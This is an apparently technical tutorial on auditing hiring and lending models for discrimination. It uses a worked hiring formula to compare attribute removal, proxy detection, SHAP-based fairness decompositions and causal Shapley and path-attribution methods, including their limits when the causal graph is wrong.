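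Žliobaitė's example has five natives and five immigrants. Salaries are 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. When the model leaves out ethnicity, its weight on education rises from 100 to 128. Žliobaitė concludes that leaving the attribute out is likely to amplify discrimination. That holds for the weight on education, but the average gap in predicted salary between natives and immigrants falls from 760 to about 333. Education already accounted for 260 of the gap, and its larger weight adds only about 73, much less than the 500 penalty that was removed.

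Retraining without the protected attribute can widen the gap between groups if the attribute's direct effect favours the group that is otherwise behind. For example, the formula 50 + 3M + 12A gives both sexes the same average. Retraining without sex lowers the weight on experience from 3 to 1.5 and opens a gap of 6 points in men's favour.

Retraining also changes which individuals lose points. Compared with 49 + 3M, the retrained formula adds 0.25(M − 8) to each score, so a man with 6 years of experience loses half a point because managers penalised women, and a woman with 10 years gains half a point.

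Žliobaitė recommends fitting the model with the protected attribute and then replacing the attribute's term with a constant, such as the term's average value. In the hiring example the constant is −1, which gives the formula in the last row of the table. The employer needs to know applicants' sex to train this model, but not to use it. The weight on experience stays at 3, so experience still carries 12 points.

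### Induced discrimination

In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz and colleagues distinguish indirect from induced discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a feature has a nonzero controlled direct effect on the decision and its relationship with A is legally unfair. Induced discrimination occurs when a change to the decision process alters the controlled direct effect of a feature associated with A. Retraining raised the value of a year of experience from 3 points to 3.25, so it induced discrimination through experience, which accounts for the 1 point. The 12 points count as indirect discrimination only if the link between sex and experience is unfair.

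Their main example is a loan clerk who sets interest rates by the formula

rate = b − S − A

where b is a base rate, S is the applicant's relative salary, and A is a code for race that is positive for White applicants and negative for others. The clerk ignores postcodes. Let P be a postcode score that is higher in wealthy neighbourhoods and has a correlation of r with race. If salary is unrelated to both and all the variables have the same variance, a model trained on the clerk's decisions without race learns

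rate = b − S − rP

The model now charges people more for living in poorer areas, which the clerk never did. Redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, worked the same way. If r is 0.6, the model retains r², or 36%, of the racial gap in rates. All of this remaining gap is induced, because postcode contributed nothing to the gap before.

Grabowicz and colleagues extend Žliobaitė's remedy to nonlinear models. They fit the model with A, then average its predictions over the values of A, weighted by their proportions in the population. For the second hiring formula, 50 + 3M − 0.5AM, this gives 50 + 2.75M.

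They tested the averaged model on simulated data, raising the correlation between A and one feature from 0 to 1. In one scenario, the outcome depended equally on A, this feature and another feature unrelated to A. When they dropped A and retrained, the correlated feature's influence grew with the correlation. The averaged model kept that influence at its original level and had a smaller difference in outcomes between the groups.

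In another scenario, without discrimination, the outcome depended on a single feature that had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute, A. An existing method that forces equal rates of positive decisions gave an irrelevant feature more influence as that feature's correlation with A increased. Methods that directly adjusted for A introduced reverse discrimination and were less accurate than the averaged model.

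The researchers also used three real datasets: German Credit, Adult Census Income and COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended. They repeated the training 30 times on COMPAS and German Credit and 10 times on Adult Census Income, holding out a fifth of the records for testing. To make the racial bias in COMPAS clearer, they removed 500 records of African-American defendants who had not reoffended. The averaged model gave A no influence and preserved the influence of the two features most correlated with it, which in COMPAS were age and the number of prior offences. Most of the competing methods left smaller differences in outcomes between groups, but they were significantly less accurate and either used A or changed the influence of a correlated feature.

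These results favour the averaged model partly because it is designed to preserve the other features' influence. An employer who thinks the 12 points are unfair would not want to preserve them. High accuracy is also a doubtful advantage if the model is predicting biased decisions.

### Mediators and proxies that the attribute does not cause

Least squares uses only the correlation between A and the other features, so the retrained formula is the same whether or not A causes them, but the causal effects differ. Sex influences experience, so its total effect on the retrained hiring score is −13 points. Suppose instead that A is religion, the proxy is a postcode, and the region where people grew up influences both. Changing someone's religion would not change their postcode, so the total effect of religion on the score would be zero. If the gap between religious groups were also 13 points, all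 of it would be a spurious effect.

The choice of remedy depends on whether A influences the feature that carries the disparity. If the feature is a mediator, the employer can ask why A influences that mediator. Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses applicants' salaries, which depend on skill but also on discrimination by employers. They advise the bank to remove the influence of race from salaries first, and only then from interest rates. If past employers had turned women away, the same correction would add 2 years to each woman's experience and subtract 2 from each man's. Both sexes would then average 8 years, and the formula 49 + 3M would give both an average of 73. If the feature is a proxy that A doesn't cause, there is no such influence to correct, and the employer must decide whether to keep the proxy in the model.

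Whether to remove a feature correlated with the protected attribute depends on its relevance to the real outcome. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that an employer can safely drop any variable correlated with sex if the model is equally accurate without it. If the variable helps predict an employee's contribution to profit, the employer may defend its use as a business necessity. Many variables both help predict the outcome and reveal the protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites a warning by Barocas and Selbst that withholding such variables often discards information that is justifiably relevant to the decision.

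Accuracy is a poor test of relevance when the training data are biased. The managers penalised women in their old ratings, so a column that correlates with sex would help predict those ratings even if it had nothing to do with job performance.

A relevant feature that is missing from the data can have the same effect as biased ratings. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers hiring models that leave out a job-relevant feature correlated with gender, such as public service. The recorded features that differ by gender then act as proxies for the missing one. The paper notes that this often looks just like label bias, meaning errors or prejudice in the recorded outcomes. In the hiring formula, the −2 could reflect managers' prejudice or a real difference that nobody recorded, and the fitted weights would be the same either way.

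A developer can also adjust a proxy instead of deleting it. For example, the length of an applicant's credit history helps to predict repayment but can reveal their age, so a lender could cap it (Sharma, 2026, *Now You See Me Now You Don't*). Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, generalises this with a learned correction to the feature, calculated from features that are not proxies.

To find proxies, Sharma looks for any range of a feature's values that is much more common inside a group than outside it, since a correlation can miss a small but revealing range. A fixed rule, such as flagging any range in which 95% of people belong to the group, would be much stricter for small groups. The range would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members if the group were half the population, but 614 times as common if it were 3%.

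In the hiring data, 12 years of experience is about 55 times as common among men as among women, if experience follows a bell curve within each sex. The test would therefore flag experience as a proxy at most plausible thresholds. It doesn't show whether sex influences experience or whether experience matters for the job. It also examines one feature at a time, but the share of the penalty that remains after retraining depends on all the features together.

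### What the plots hid in a hiring simulation

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated an auditor who can feed inputs to a hiring model and record its outputs but cannot look inside it. They simulated 2,000 job seekers whose experience increased with age, at a different rate for each gender. More experience raised the chance of an interview. Age also directly raised that chance for one gender and lowered it for the other.

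The application rate among job seekers fell with age in a way that depended on gender, so 23% of one gender and 63% of the other applied, or 42% overall. These rates imply that the first gender made up about half of the job seekers but only about 29% of the applicants.

Hansen and Loftus trained one model on experience alone and another on experience, age, gender and their interactions. The partial dependence plot for the experience-only model is a single rising curve. Gender has no plot because it is not an input, and the experience curve can't show that gender affects how much experience people gain with age, or that the interview decisions in the training data treated older people differently by gender. For the second model, Hansen and Loftus drew separate curves for different groups so that opposite effects would not cancel out.

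They also fitted the experience-only model twice, once to the applicants and once to all 2,000 job seekers, to show that a curve based on applicants can misrepresent the population. This problem would remain even if the auditor had perfect access to the model. People who never applied have no scores, so comparing scores leaves out whatever discouraged them from applying.

Hansen and Loftus question whether any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can support a valid audit. This doubt is too strong for mediators and proxies. An auditor who knows the applicants' gender can compare average scores by gender and see the gap, whatever the model's inputs are. But the comparison doesn't explain the gap, and it covers only people who applied.

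### Comparing average attributions between groups

The auditor can also break the gap down by feature. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* calculates each feature's average SHAP value for women and for men and plots the differences, which add up to the gap, as bars. In the retrained hiring model, the bar for experience is the full 13 points. The bar doesn't separate the 12 points that experience already contributed before retraining from the 1 point that retraining added.

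The article tests the method on simulated loan applications in which men and women are equally likely to default. In one scenario, the data understate women's incomes, which raises their predicted risk. The bar for reported income correctly shows the source of the increase. But the article points out that the plot would look the same if women really earned less. Correcting the records would solve the problem only if the incomes had been understated.

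In another scenario, the incomes are accurate but the data record a default rate of 30% for women instead of the true 40%. No gap appears at first, because none of the model's inputs is correlated with sex. The article then adds a score for purchases from "brand X", which is higher for women on average but does not affect defaults. The model uses this score to reproduce the error in the default records, and a gap appears in the bar for brand X. Sex influences the purchases in this simulation, so brand X is a mediator of the model's output, but unlike experience, it is irrelevant to the real outcome.

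The bars for individual features can reveal biases that cancel in the total. When the simulation also understates women's job histories, the two errors roughly offset each other and the overall gap is too small to detect, but the bars for brand X and job history still show both. SHAP's article then adds sex to the model to find the source of each disparity. The brand X disparity moves entirely to sex, while the job history disparity stays with job history. The article concludes that the first came from the default records and the second from the job history feature itself.

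In the hiring example, adding sex back reduces the bar for experience from 13 to 12, which isolates the 1 point. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes earlier work that compared a feature's weight with and without the protected attribute in the same way. According to the paper, this comparison is unreliable when features nearly duplicate each other. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can give two identical features a weight of 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 if the other is absent. The weight doubles regardless of which feature the outcome depends on.

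SHAP values have a similar weakness. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can reflect each model faithfully, stay stable under retraining and put every feature in order. If two collinear features are interchangeable, retraining with another random seed can reverse their order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The bars for each model still add up to its gap, but whether an auditor attributes that gap to postcode or income could depend on which model they examine. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% but reports interchangeable features as tied.

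Equal averages also don't guarantee equal treatment. In a counterexample from *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), a model's only input takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute A is the square of that input. Both groups average zero, so every bar is zero, but one group's scores are twice as spread out, and only members of that group would pass a high threshold. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves more generally that independence between A and each feature's SHAP values neither implies nor follows from independence between A and the model's output.

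Two features can contribute equally to a gap between groups but call for different responses. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) imagine that income raises both sexes' acceptance rates but raises men's more, while marital status helps men and hurts women. Reducing the role of income narrows the gap by lowering acceptance for everyone, whereas reducing the role of marital status raises women's acceptance rate. An auditor therefore needs a feature's average contribution for each group as well as the difference between them. In the Census Income data, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found with most of their methods that age and weekly hours penalised women and that marital status penalised men. These results show which features contribute to the disparities, but not why women work fewer paid hours or whether hours should count.

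### Relative feature importance

Another way to look for A's influence is to measure how much of a feature's importance depends on its link with A. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) modifies permutation importance to measure this. The auditor can shuffle experience separately among men and among women, instead of across all applicants. Each person gets someone else's experience, but men still have more than women on average. If importance is lower than under an ordinary shuffle, the difference is due to the link between experience and sex.

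For the retrained hiring model, the increase in squared error is

2 × (slope of the ratings) × (slope of the model) × (variance of experience)

Across all applicants, the ratings and the model's predictions both rise by 3.25 points per year of experience, and the variance of experience is 8, so ordinary permutation importance is 2 × 3.25 × 3.25 × 8 = 169. Within each sex, the ratings rise by only 3 points per year and the variance is 4, so relative importance is 2 × 3 × 3.25 × 4 = 78. More than half of the importance of experience therefore depends on its link with sex. For the original formula, which includes sex, the ordinary and relative importance are 144 and 72. The importance of experience falls by half there too, although experience has not taken over any of the effect of sex, so a drop is not evidence of induced discrimination.

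König and colleagues prove that the relative importance of an attribute the model doesn't use is always zero, so the auditor has to look at the other features. They demonstrate the method with a linear model trained without a variable C. The outcome depends equally on C and two of the features, X₁ and X₂. A third feature, X₃, is related to the outcome only through C. Because C is missing, the model gives X₃ a weight of 0.67 and increases the weight of X₂ from 1 to 1.17. When the shuffle preserves each feature's link with C, the importance of X₁ doesn't change, that of X₂ falls and that of X₃ disappears. The auditor needs data on C to run this test, even though the model was trained without it.

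The method can also allow for a mediator that the auditor considers acceptable. In another simulation, A affects the outcome along two routes, one of which passes through such a mediator. The researchers first preserve each feature's link with the mediator, then its link with A as well. The second step doesn't change the importance of the feature on the accepted route, but it further reduces the importance of the feature on the other route, because only that feature carries influence from A that the mediator doesn't explain.

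A follow-up paper by König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, presents a method that divides a feature's importance among several sources of information. Its medical example involves prostate cancer labels that wrongly depend on a protein called PSA. The developers leave PSA out of the model, but cycling raises PSA levels, so the model uses cycling as a proxy. The method attributes all of cycling's importance to PSA, which suggests removing cycling from the model. The method requires no causal graph, so it can't reveal that cycling influences PSA and not the reverse.

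Relative importance has no sign, so it doesn't show which group a feature favours. It also requires realistic replacement values, which are easy to obtain by shuffling within each sex but hard to generate when the attribute is continuous or there are many variables to preserve. König and colleagues warn that a zero is difficult to interpret. A feature's importance may not change because the feature is unrelated to A, the model fits poorly, or the error measure misses the relationship.

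## Attribution methods that include mediated influence

A Shapley method sets a person's features one at a time and fills in the features it hasn't set yet. Marginal Shapley values fill them in from randomly chosen records, so setting a woman's sex leaves her expected experience at the overall average of 8 years. If the calculation used the women's average of 6 years instead, setting sex would also lower her expected experience, and sex would receive some of the credit that otherwise goes to experience.

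### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Conditional Shapley values fill in the unset features with values typical of people who share the features already set. Suppose the hiring formula is 50 + 3M, where M is experience. All applicants together average 74 points, and women average 68. If the calculation sets a woman's sex first, her expected score falls by 6 points. If it sets her experience first, setting her sex then changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives sex an attribution of −3 for a woman and, by the same reasoning, +3 for a man, a gap of 6 points even though the formula does not use sex. The other 6 points of the 12-point difference in average scores are attributed to experience.

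*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the dispute over whether to credit features for mediated influence the "indirect influence debate". Adler and others defend such credit because it can expose proxies, as in redlining. In their view, a feature's information is present in a model if the remaining features can predict it. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that can't change the output. Rewriting the model without that feature could leave every score unchanged, so it is debatable whether the feature is an input at all.

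Kumar and colleagues argue that both positions lead to serious problems. Conditional values depend on which columns the auditor counts as features. If the data also list experience in months, the extra column adds no information but raises the number of features to three. Sex then comes before both versions of experience in only a third of the possible orders, so the gap in sex's attribution falls from 6 points to 4. Two fairness audits of the same function could therefore disagree. Conditional values also require a model of how the features relate to each other. One version of SHAP for tree-based models avoids this by inferring the relationships from the trees, but it can't credit a feature that the trees don't use.

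Marginal values have a different weakness in that they test the model on unrealistic records. Slack and others exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic records but behave fairly on the artificial ones that a common SHAP algorithm generates. The resulting attributions make these models look fair.

Conditional values also can't distinguish causes from correlations, which is a problem for audits. In the earlier example, where region influences both religion and postcode, religion has no effect on the score. If M is the postcode score and the numbers match those for sex and experience, conditional values still give religion a gap of 6 points. Conditional values measure how knowing A changes the expected score, whereas marginal values measure how the function responds to A. An auditor who wants the effect of A on the score also needs a causal graph.

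### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues fill in the unset features with the values they would take if somebody intervened to set the others. If S is the group of features already set, the expected output is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where X stands for all the features, x_S for the person's own values of those in S, and do( ) for an intervention. Setting sex changes the expected experience, because the causal graph has an arrow from sex to experience. Setting experience leaves sex as it was, because no arrow runs the other way.

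For the original formula, 50 + 3M − 2A, the average score is 73. If the calculation sets a woman's sex first and keeps experience at 8 years, her expected score falls to 72, so the direct part of the step is −1. Letting experience fall to 6 years in response then lowers the expected score to 66, so the indirect part is −6. If the calculation sets her experience first, setting her sex afterwards subtracts 1 point and has no indirect part, because no other feature is left to change.

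Averaging the two orders gives sex an attribution of −4 for a woman (−1 direct and −3 indirect) and +4 for a man. The gap between them is 8 points, of which 2 are direct and 6 are indirect.

The table compares the methods on this formula. The last two columns show how many points higher men's average attribution is than women's, and they always add up to 14. The conditional values assume that experience follows a bell curve within each sex.

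| Method | Values used for unset features | Sex | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Random records | 2 | 12 |
| Conditional | Records that resemble the set features | about 7.4 | about 6.6 |
| Causal, symmetric | Values under an intervention on the set features | 8 | 6 |
| Causal, asymmetric (sex before experience) | Values under an intervention on the set features | 14 | 0 |

The conditional figure for sex is slightly below 8 because experience partly predicts a person's sex. When the calculation sets experience first, it attributes some of the 2-point penalty to experience.

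The symmetric causal figure of 8 differs from the total effect because half of the orders set experience before sex. In those orders, the calculation credits experience with its own influence, even though sex caused part of it. As a result, the two features share the 12 mediated points equally. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a small example of the same sharing. The outcome equals a mediator that closely follows its cause, and the cause and the mediator each receive 0.25.

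The mediated influence credited to sex also depends on how many steps of the route the auditor includes as features. Suppose sex affects experience only through career breaks, and the auditor adds career breaks as a feature. Sex now gets credit for the route only when it comes before both career breaks and experience, which happens in a third of the orders. Its share of the 12 points falls from 6 to 4, and its gap falls from 8 to 6, even though neither the formula nor the effect of sex has changed. An auditor should therefore not report a symmetric causal value as the effect of a protected attribute.

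Splitting the values into direct and indirect parts is still useful. In the formula 50 + 3M + 12A, a bonus for women offsets their shorter experience, and the symmetric causal values for sex show a gap of 6 points in women's favour. This gap combines a direct part of 12 points in women's favour with an indirect part of 6 points in men's. An auditor who saw only the combined figure would underestimate the bonus by half.

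### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and others proposed using only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the hiring example, sex must come before experience, which leaves one order. Setting sex changes the expected score from 73 to 66 for a woman and to 80 for a man, so the attributions to sex differ by the full 14 points, of which 2 are direct and 12 indirect.

Experience gets credit only for what sex doesn't explain. A woman with 10 years of experience has 4 more than the average woman, so her attribution for experience is 3 × 4 = +12. A man with 10 years gets zero because 10 years is the average for men. These attributions average zero within each sex, so the gap between men and women in the attribution for experience disappears.

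The order can also be partial. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies asymmetric values to genetic data, gives an example with three features, G, D and C. The only requirement is that G comes before D, so the permitted orders are GDC, GCD and CGD, each weighted one third. An auditor could likewise require sex to come before experience without deciding where to place an unrelated feature.

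Heskes and colleagues think the choice between symmetric and asymmetric values depends on the context. Some theories of causal judgement suggest that people imagine events in several orders, which resembles the symmetric version. Others suggest that people mainly blame the root cause when events follow each other in time. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to the symmetric version because it sets a mediator to a person's value without also setting the cause that helped produce it.

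Heskes and colleagues compared an October day and a December day, both about 13 °C, in real bicycle-rental data. Asymmetric values strongly emphasised the season, while symmetric causal values credited both season and temperature.

For a protected attribute that people have from birth, the asymmetric version better fits the question of how much lower women score because they are women. It is also the easiest to compute. If A comes before every other feature, its attribution is the average score under A = a minus the overall average. If nothing confounds A, the group averages are enough to calculate this attribution, and the causal graph is needed only to divide the rest among the other features.

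The original version by Frye and others uses conditional distributions instead of interventions. When A comes first in the ordering, the gap in A's attribution is therefore the raw disparity, including any spurious effect. In the religion example, an auditor who put religion before postcode would attribute the whole disparity to religion. Heskes and colleagues recommend combining the ordering with interventions, so that religion gets no attribution for a correlation produced by a confounder.

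Asymmetric values can also be unstable. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes/no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets an attribution of 0.25. If the analyst declares that one feature comes before the other, its attribution drops to 0 and the other's rises to 0.5, even if the causal link between them has zero strength. This happens because knowing only one of the features doesn't help to predict the output, so the feature that comes last gets the full attribution. An auditor who put A first would find that A has an attribution of zero, even though the model depends on A for every person. The asymmetric value of sex is also zero under 50 + 3M + 12A, because its direct and indirect parts cancel.

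For features in the middle of a large graph, the number of permitted orders can be enormous. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) reduce the work by grouping orders in which the same features come before the one being scored. All orders in a group give that feature the same credit. One of their test graphs has 741 billion permitted orders but only about 2,003 groups per feature on average, and finding all the groups took less than a second. The exact algorithm works on tree-shaped graphs. For other graphs, they propose sampling orders, which gave an average relative error of about 8% with 1,000 samples. They warn that large or dense graphs remain difficult.

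### What a feature inherits from its causes

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) proposes another way to separate what a variable adds from what it inherits. In the paper's example, a delay to train A delays train B, which then delays train C. Train B's "intrinsic" contribution is only the delay it adds to the one it inherited from A.

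In the hiring example, let N be the difference between a person's experience and the average for their sex. Men average 10 years and women 6, so M = 10 − 4A + N. Substituting this into 50 + 3M − 2A gives

f = 80 − 14A + 3N

The variance of the scores is 85, of which 49 comes from sex and 36 from N. Sex therefore accounts for 58% of the variance, although permutation importance ranked experience above it by 72 to 1.

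This measure has no sign, and like the total effect, it is zero for sex under 50 + 3M + 12A. It also requires more than a causal graph because, as Janzing and colleagues note, different equations can fit the same graph and data but give different intrinsic contributions.

### Credit for routes through the graph

Some methods assign credit to the arrows or routes of the causal graph, so that an auditor can see how A's influence reaches the score. In a comparison of the average woman with the average man, one such method, Shapley Flow, would assign −2 points to the arrow from sex to the score and −12 points to each of the two arrows on the route through experience. The −12 appears twice because the same influence passes along both arrows. The credits on any set of arrows that cuts the graph between sex and the score add up to −14.

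Sun and colleagues criticise Shapley Flow for assuming that only features without causes can contribute anything new. Under that assumption, experience could only pass on the influence of sex, even though people of the same sex differ in experience. Their method, DAG-SHAP, sets arrows rather than features one at a time. It uses only orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows.

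In the additive hiring example, DAG-SHAP attributes a gap of 2 points to the arrow from sex to the score and a gap of 12 points to the arrow from sex to experience. The total for sex is 14, as with asymmetric values, but DAG-SHAP also shows the two routes separately.

DAG-SHAP handles interactions differently from asymmetric values. Under the formula 50 + 3M − 0.5AM, women gain half a point less than men per year of experience. Asymmetric values give every woman −7.5 for sex. DAG-SHAP gives −7.5 to a woman with 6 years of experience and about −7.8 to a woman with 10, because in some of its orders the direct arrow's contribution depends on her own experience. It divides the 15-point gap between the groups into 11 points through experience and 4 direct, halfway between the splits from changing sex first (10 and 5) and changing experience first (12 and 3).

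Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on census data with a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They measured error as the distance from a benchmark, which they calculated by splitting each cause into separate copies, one for each of its arrows. DAG-SHAP's average error was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for symmetric causal values, 0.29 for marginal values and 0.63 for asymmetric values. The benchmark depends on the researchers' view of how to divide credit, so the experiment mainly shows that DAG-SHAP implements that view accurately. On a simulated graph with 100 features and 200 arrows, evaluating 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel threads.

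*PWSHAP* (Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for one binary variable of special interest, such as a medical treatment or a protected attribute. Its motivating example is university admissions, where a single score for sex would combine a fair effect through the choice of department with an unfair effect through an admissions officer's prejudice.

PWSHAP compares the expected output for the two values of A, first without and then with knowledge of the mediator. In the additive hiring example, the difference between women and men is −14 when experience is unknown and −2 when it is known, so −12 comes through experience. When A and experience interact, the mediated part varies from person to person. Under 50 + 3M − 0.5AM, it is −15 − (−5) = −10 at 10 years of experience and −15 − (−3) = −12 at 6 years. Ter-Minassian and colleagues argue that causal Shapley values do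 not show this kind of variation.

The method uses conditional distributions, which protects it from the attack by Slack and others. It assumes that A influences the outcome and that the graph matches the independences found in the data. The directions of the arrows affect how the result is interpreted, but not how it is calculated. The −12 is a mediated effect if sex influences experience, but the calculation would give the same number for religion and postcode, where it would reflect confounding.

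### Total dependence plots

Attributions explain individual predictions, but an auditor may prefer to see the model's average response to A. Loftus and colleagues construct a total dependence plot as follows:

1. For each value of A on the horizontal axis, use the causal model to set A to that value in every record.
2. Recompute the features that A influences, keeping whatever is particular to each person.
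3. Run the predictive model on the new records.
4. Draw a curve for each person, and average these curves to get the main one.

The second step distinguishes this from a partial dependence plot. For example, a woman with 7 years of experience has 1 year more than the average woman. If the causal model is M = 10 − 4A + N, her N is +1, so as a man she would have 11 years. Her score under 50 + 3M − 2A would rise from 69 to 83. The average curve rises from 66 to 80, showing the total effect of 14 points, whereas the partial dependence plot shows only 2.

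The plot also works for an attribute that the model doesn't use. The analyst treats the model as a function that takes A as an input and ignores it, while the causal model still changes the other features when A changes. For the retrained hiring model, 47 + 3.25M, the same woman's score rises from 69.75 to 82.75, so the plot shows the remaining effect of 13 points. Causal Shapley values can also show such an effect, since they credit a feature for influence that reaches the model only through other features, although Loftus and colleagues write that other methods can't do this.

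The causal model only has to describe the plotted feature and what that feature influences. It doesn't have to come from the developer of the model being explained. A regulator could use its own causal model, including any causal assumptions the law requires it to make.

If several causal graphs are plausible, the analyst can draw the plot for each and shade the area between the curves. Loftus and colleagues do this for their simulated salary data, with one graph in which parental income affects school funding and one in which it doesn't. In the hiring example, the band would run from 2 points, the effect without an arrow from sex to experience, to 14 points, the effect with it. The band reflects only the graphs that the analyst thought to include, so it is not a confidence interval.

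### Computing do-Shapley values exactly

Causal Shapley values are also called do-Shapley values, although Sun and colleagues use this name only for explanations of the real outcome Y. In either sense, they have been hard to compute. With d features there are 2^d combinations to set, or more than a million for 20 features. For each combination, older methods needed a separate formula expressing the effect of the intervention in terms of observed data. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, instead train one causal model that can estimate every effect the data can determine. They also speed up the calculation by reusing results when two combinations must have the same effect.

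Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, build an exact method on this reuse. If sex affects an outcome only through experience, setting both sex and experience has the same effect as setting experience alone. The method groups equivalent combinations like these and evaluates each group once. Its running time is proportional to the number of groups, r, which ranges from about d to 2^d depending on the graph.

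The researchers tested the method on 156 datasets, and r was often far below 2^d. With fewer than r evaluations, their estimates were still more accurate than those of existing methods, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Once evaluations reached r, the error fell to the limit of the computer's precision. Existing methods still had errors after twice as many evaluations.

Witter and colleagues also simplify the check on whether the data can determine the values. They prove that checking the effect of setting each feature alone is enough, so 20 features require 20 checks instead of up to a million. An analyst can run these checks before training a causal model.

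These savings may not help much in an audit of a model's output. A combination is redundant only if some of its features have no unblocked route to the outcome. A predictive model usually uses all its features directly, so no feature can completely block another, and r is 2^d. The method is most useful for real outcomes with few direct causes, or for models that ignore most of the features in the graph.

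The experiments also don't test whether the attributions are causally correct. The researchers learned a graph from each dataset and treated it as correct, so the errors measure only how accurately the attributions were computed from that graph. They left testing sensitivity to mistakes in the graph for future work.

### When the causal model is wrong

All these methods need a causal model of the inputs to separate mediated influence from correlation. Marginal Shapley values correspond to the special case in which no input influences another. If an auditor wrongly leaves out the arrow from sex to experience, even software for causal Shapley values gives the marginal result of 2 points.

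Adding a false arrow causes the opposite error. In the religion example, with the formula 50 + 3M, the total effect of religion is zero. If the auditor draws an arrow from religion to postcode, the gap for religion comes out as 6 points with symmetric causal values and 12 with asymmetric values or the total dependence plot.

Such a mistake often can't be detected from the data alone. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal models in which the same two features have the same joint distribution. The first feature influences the second in one model, the second influences the first in another, a confounder influences both in a third, and the two features influence each other in the fourth. The correct causal attributions differ between the models, but no amount of data on these two features would show which model is right.

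A lack of correlation isn't conclusive either. Witter and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable exactly cancels the effect of one variable on another, so the two are uncorrelated even though raising the first by one unit would raise the second by one unit. The same data are consistent with no effect.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm to learn the graph from the data, then weights each feature's attribution by the strength of its causal routes to the outcome. The auditor doesn't have to draw a graph, but such algorithms can leave several graphs that fit the data equally well. Background knowledge can rule out some of them, such as any graph in which work experience influences a person's sex at birth. Deciding how education, occupation and income influence each other is harder, and the attribution each receives depends on that decision.

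The software can also introduce false arrows. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, used causal Shapley values to explain how a neural network controlled a robot arm. Their implementation required arranging all the features in layers, with each layer influencing the later ones. The lever's target angle didn't influence any other feature but still needed a place in the order, so they put it first and relied on the algorithm to estimate an influence close to zero. The layers also implied that the arm's joints influenced its gripper, which wasn't necessarily true. An auditor with sex and age in the data would face the same difficulty, since neither influences the other but both may influence experience.

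Besides a correct graph, the methods need estimates of how strongly each feature responds to the features that influence it. The implementation by Heskes and colleagues assumes that all the features jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, which can't be exactly true of a yes/no attribute such as sex.

Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity of asymmetric values to prior knowledge a significant limitation. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong causal model can produce a misleading plot, but argue that any causal explanation requires causal assumptions. An auditor studying a protected attribute can reduce the risk by making as few assumptions as possible. Estimating the total effect of sex on the hiring score requires assuming only that nothing confounds sex with the other inputs. Dividing that effect between experience, education and occupation also requires assumptions about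 how those features affect one another, so the 14-point total is more reliable than any breakdown of it.

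## Splitting a group disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

An audit usually begins with the raw disparity, the difference between the groups' average scores. In the hiring example so far, this equals the total effect of sex, 14 points, because nothing confounds sex with experience. With a confounder, the two can differ.

Suppose that applicants who grew up in a city gather 5 more years of experience than the rest, and that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women grew up in one. Suppose also that being a woman costs 3 years of experience:

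M = 7 + 5Z − 3A + N

Here Z is 1 for applicants from a city and 0 for everyone else, and N is whatever is particular to the person. Men still average 10 years (7 + 5 × 0.6) and women 6 years (4 + 5 × 0.4), so the formula 50 + 3M − 2A still gives averages of 80 and 66. But if the same men had been women, they would have had only 3 fewer years of experience, and their average would be 69. The total effect of sex is therefore −11 and its direct effect is −2, so the raw disparity of −14 measures neither. The remaining 3 points of the disparity are spurious because they arise from a larger share of men coming from cities, which is not an effect of being a man.

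*Causal Fairness Analysis* mentions a real example of such a link between sex and place. China's one-child policy mainly affected urban areas and shifted the sex ratio towards men.

### The standard fairness model

An analyst needs a causal graph to separate these parts, but it doesn't have to be detailed. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, introduced a template called the standard fairness model, which *Causal Fairness Analysis*, by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, later developed into a general method. The template sorts the variables into four groups:

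- the protected attribute A
- the confounders Z, which A does not influence, such as age
- the mediators M, which A may influence, such as education or work experience
- the outcome Y, which can be a real outcome or a model's score.

Arrows run from A and Z to M, and from all three to Y. A dashed line between A and Z means that they may share an unrecorded cause, which the analyst need not specify. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, so the assumptions lie in what the graph leaves out. For example, the graph assumes that no unrecorded variable influences both the mediators and the outcome.

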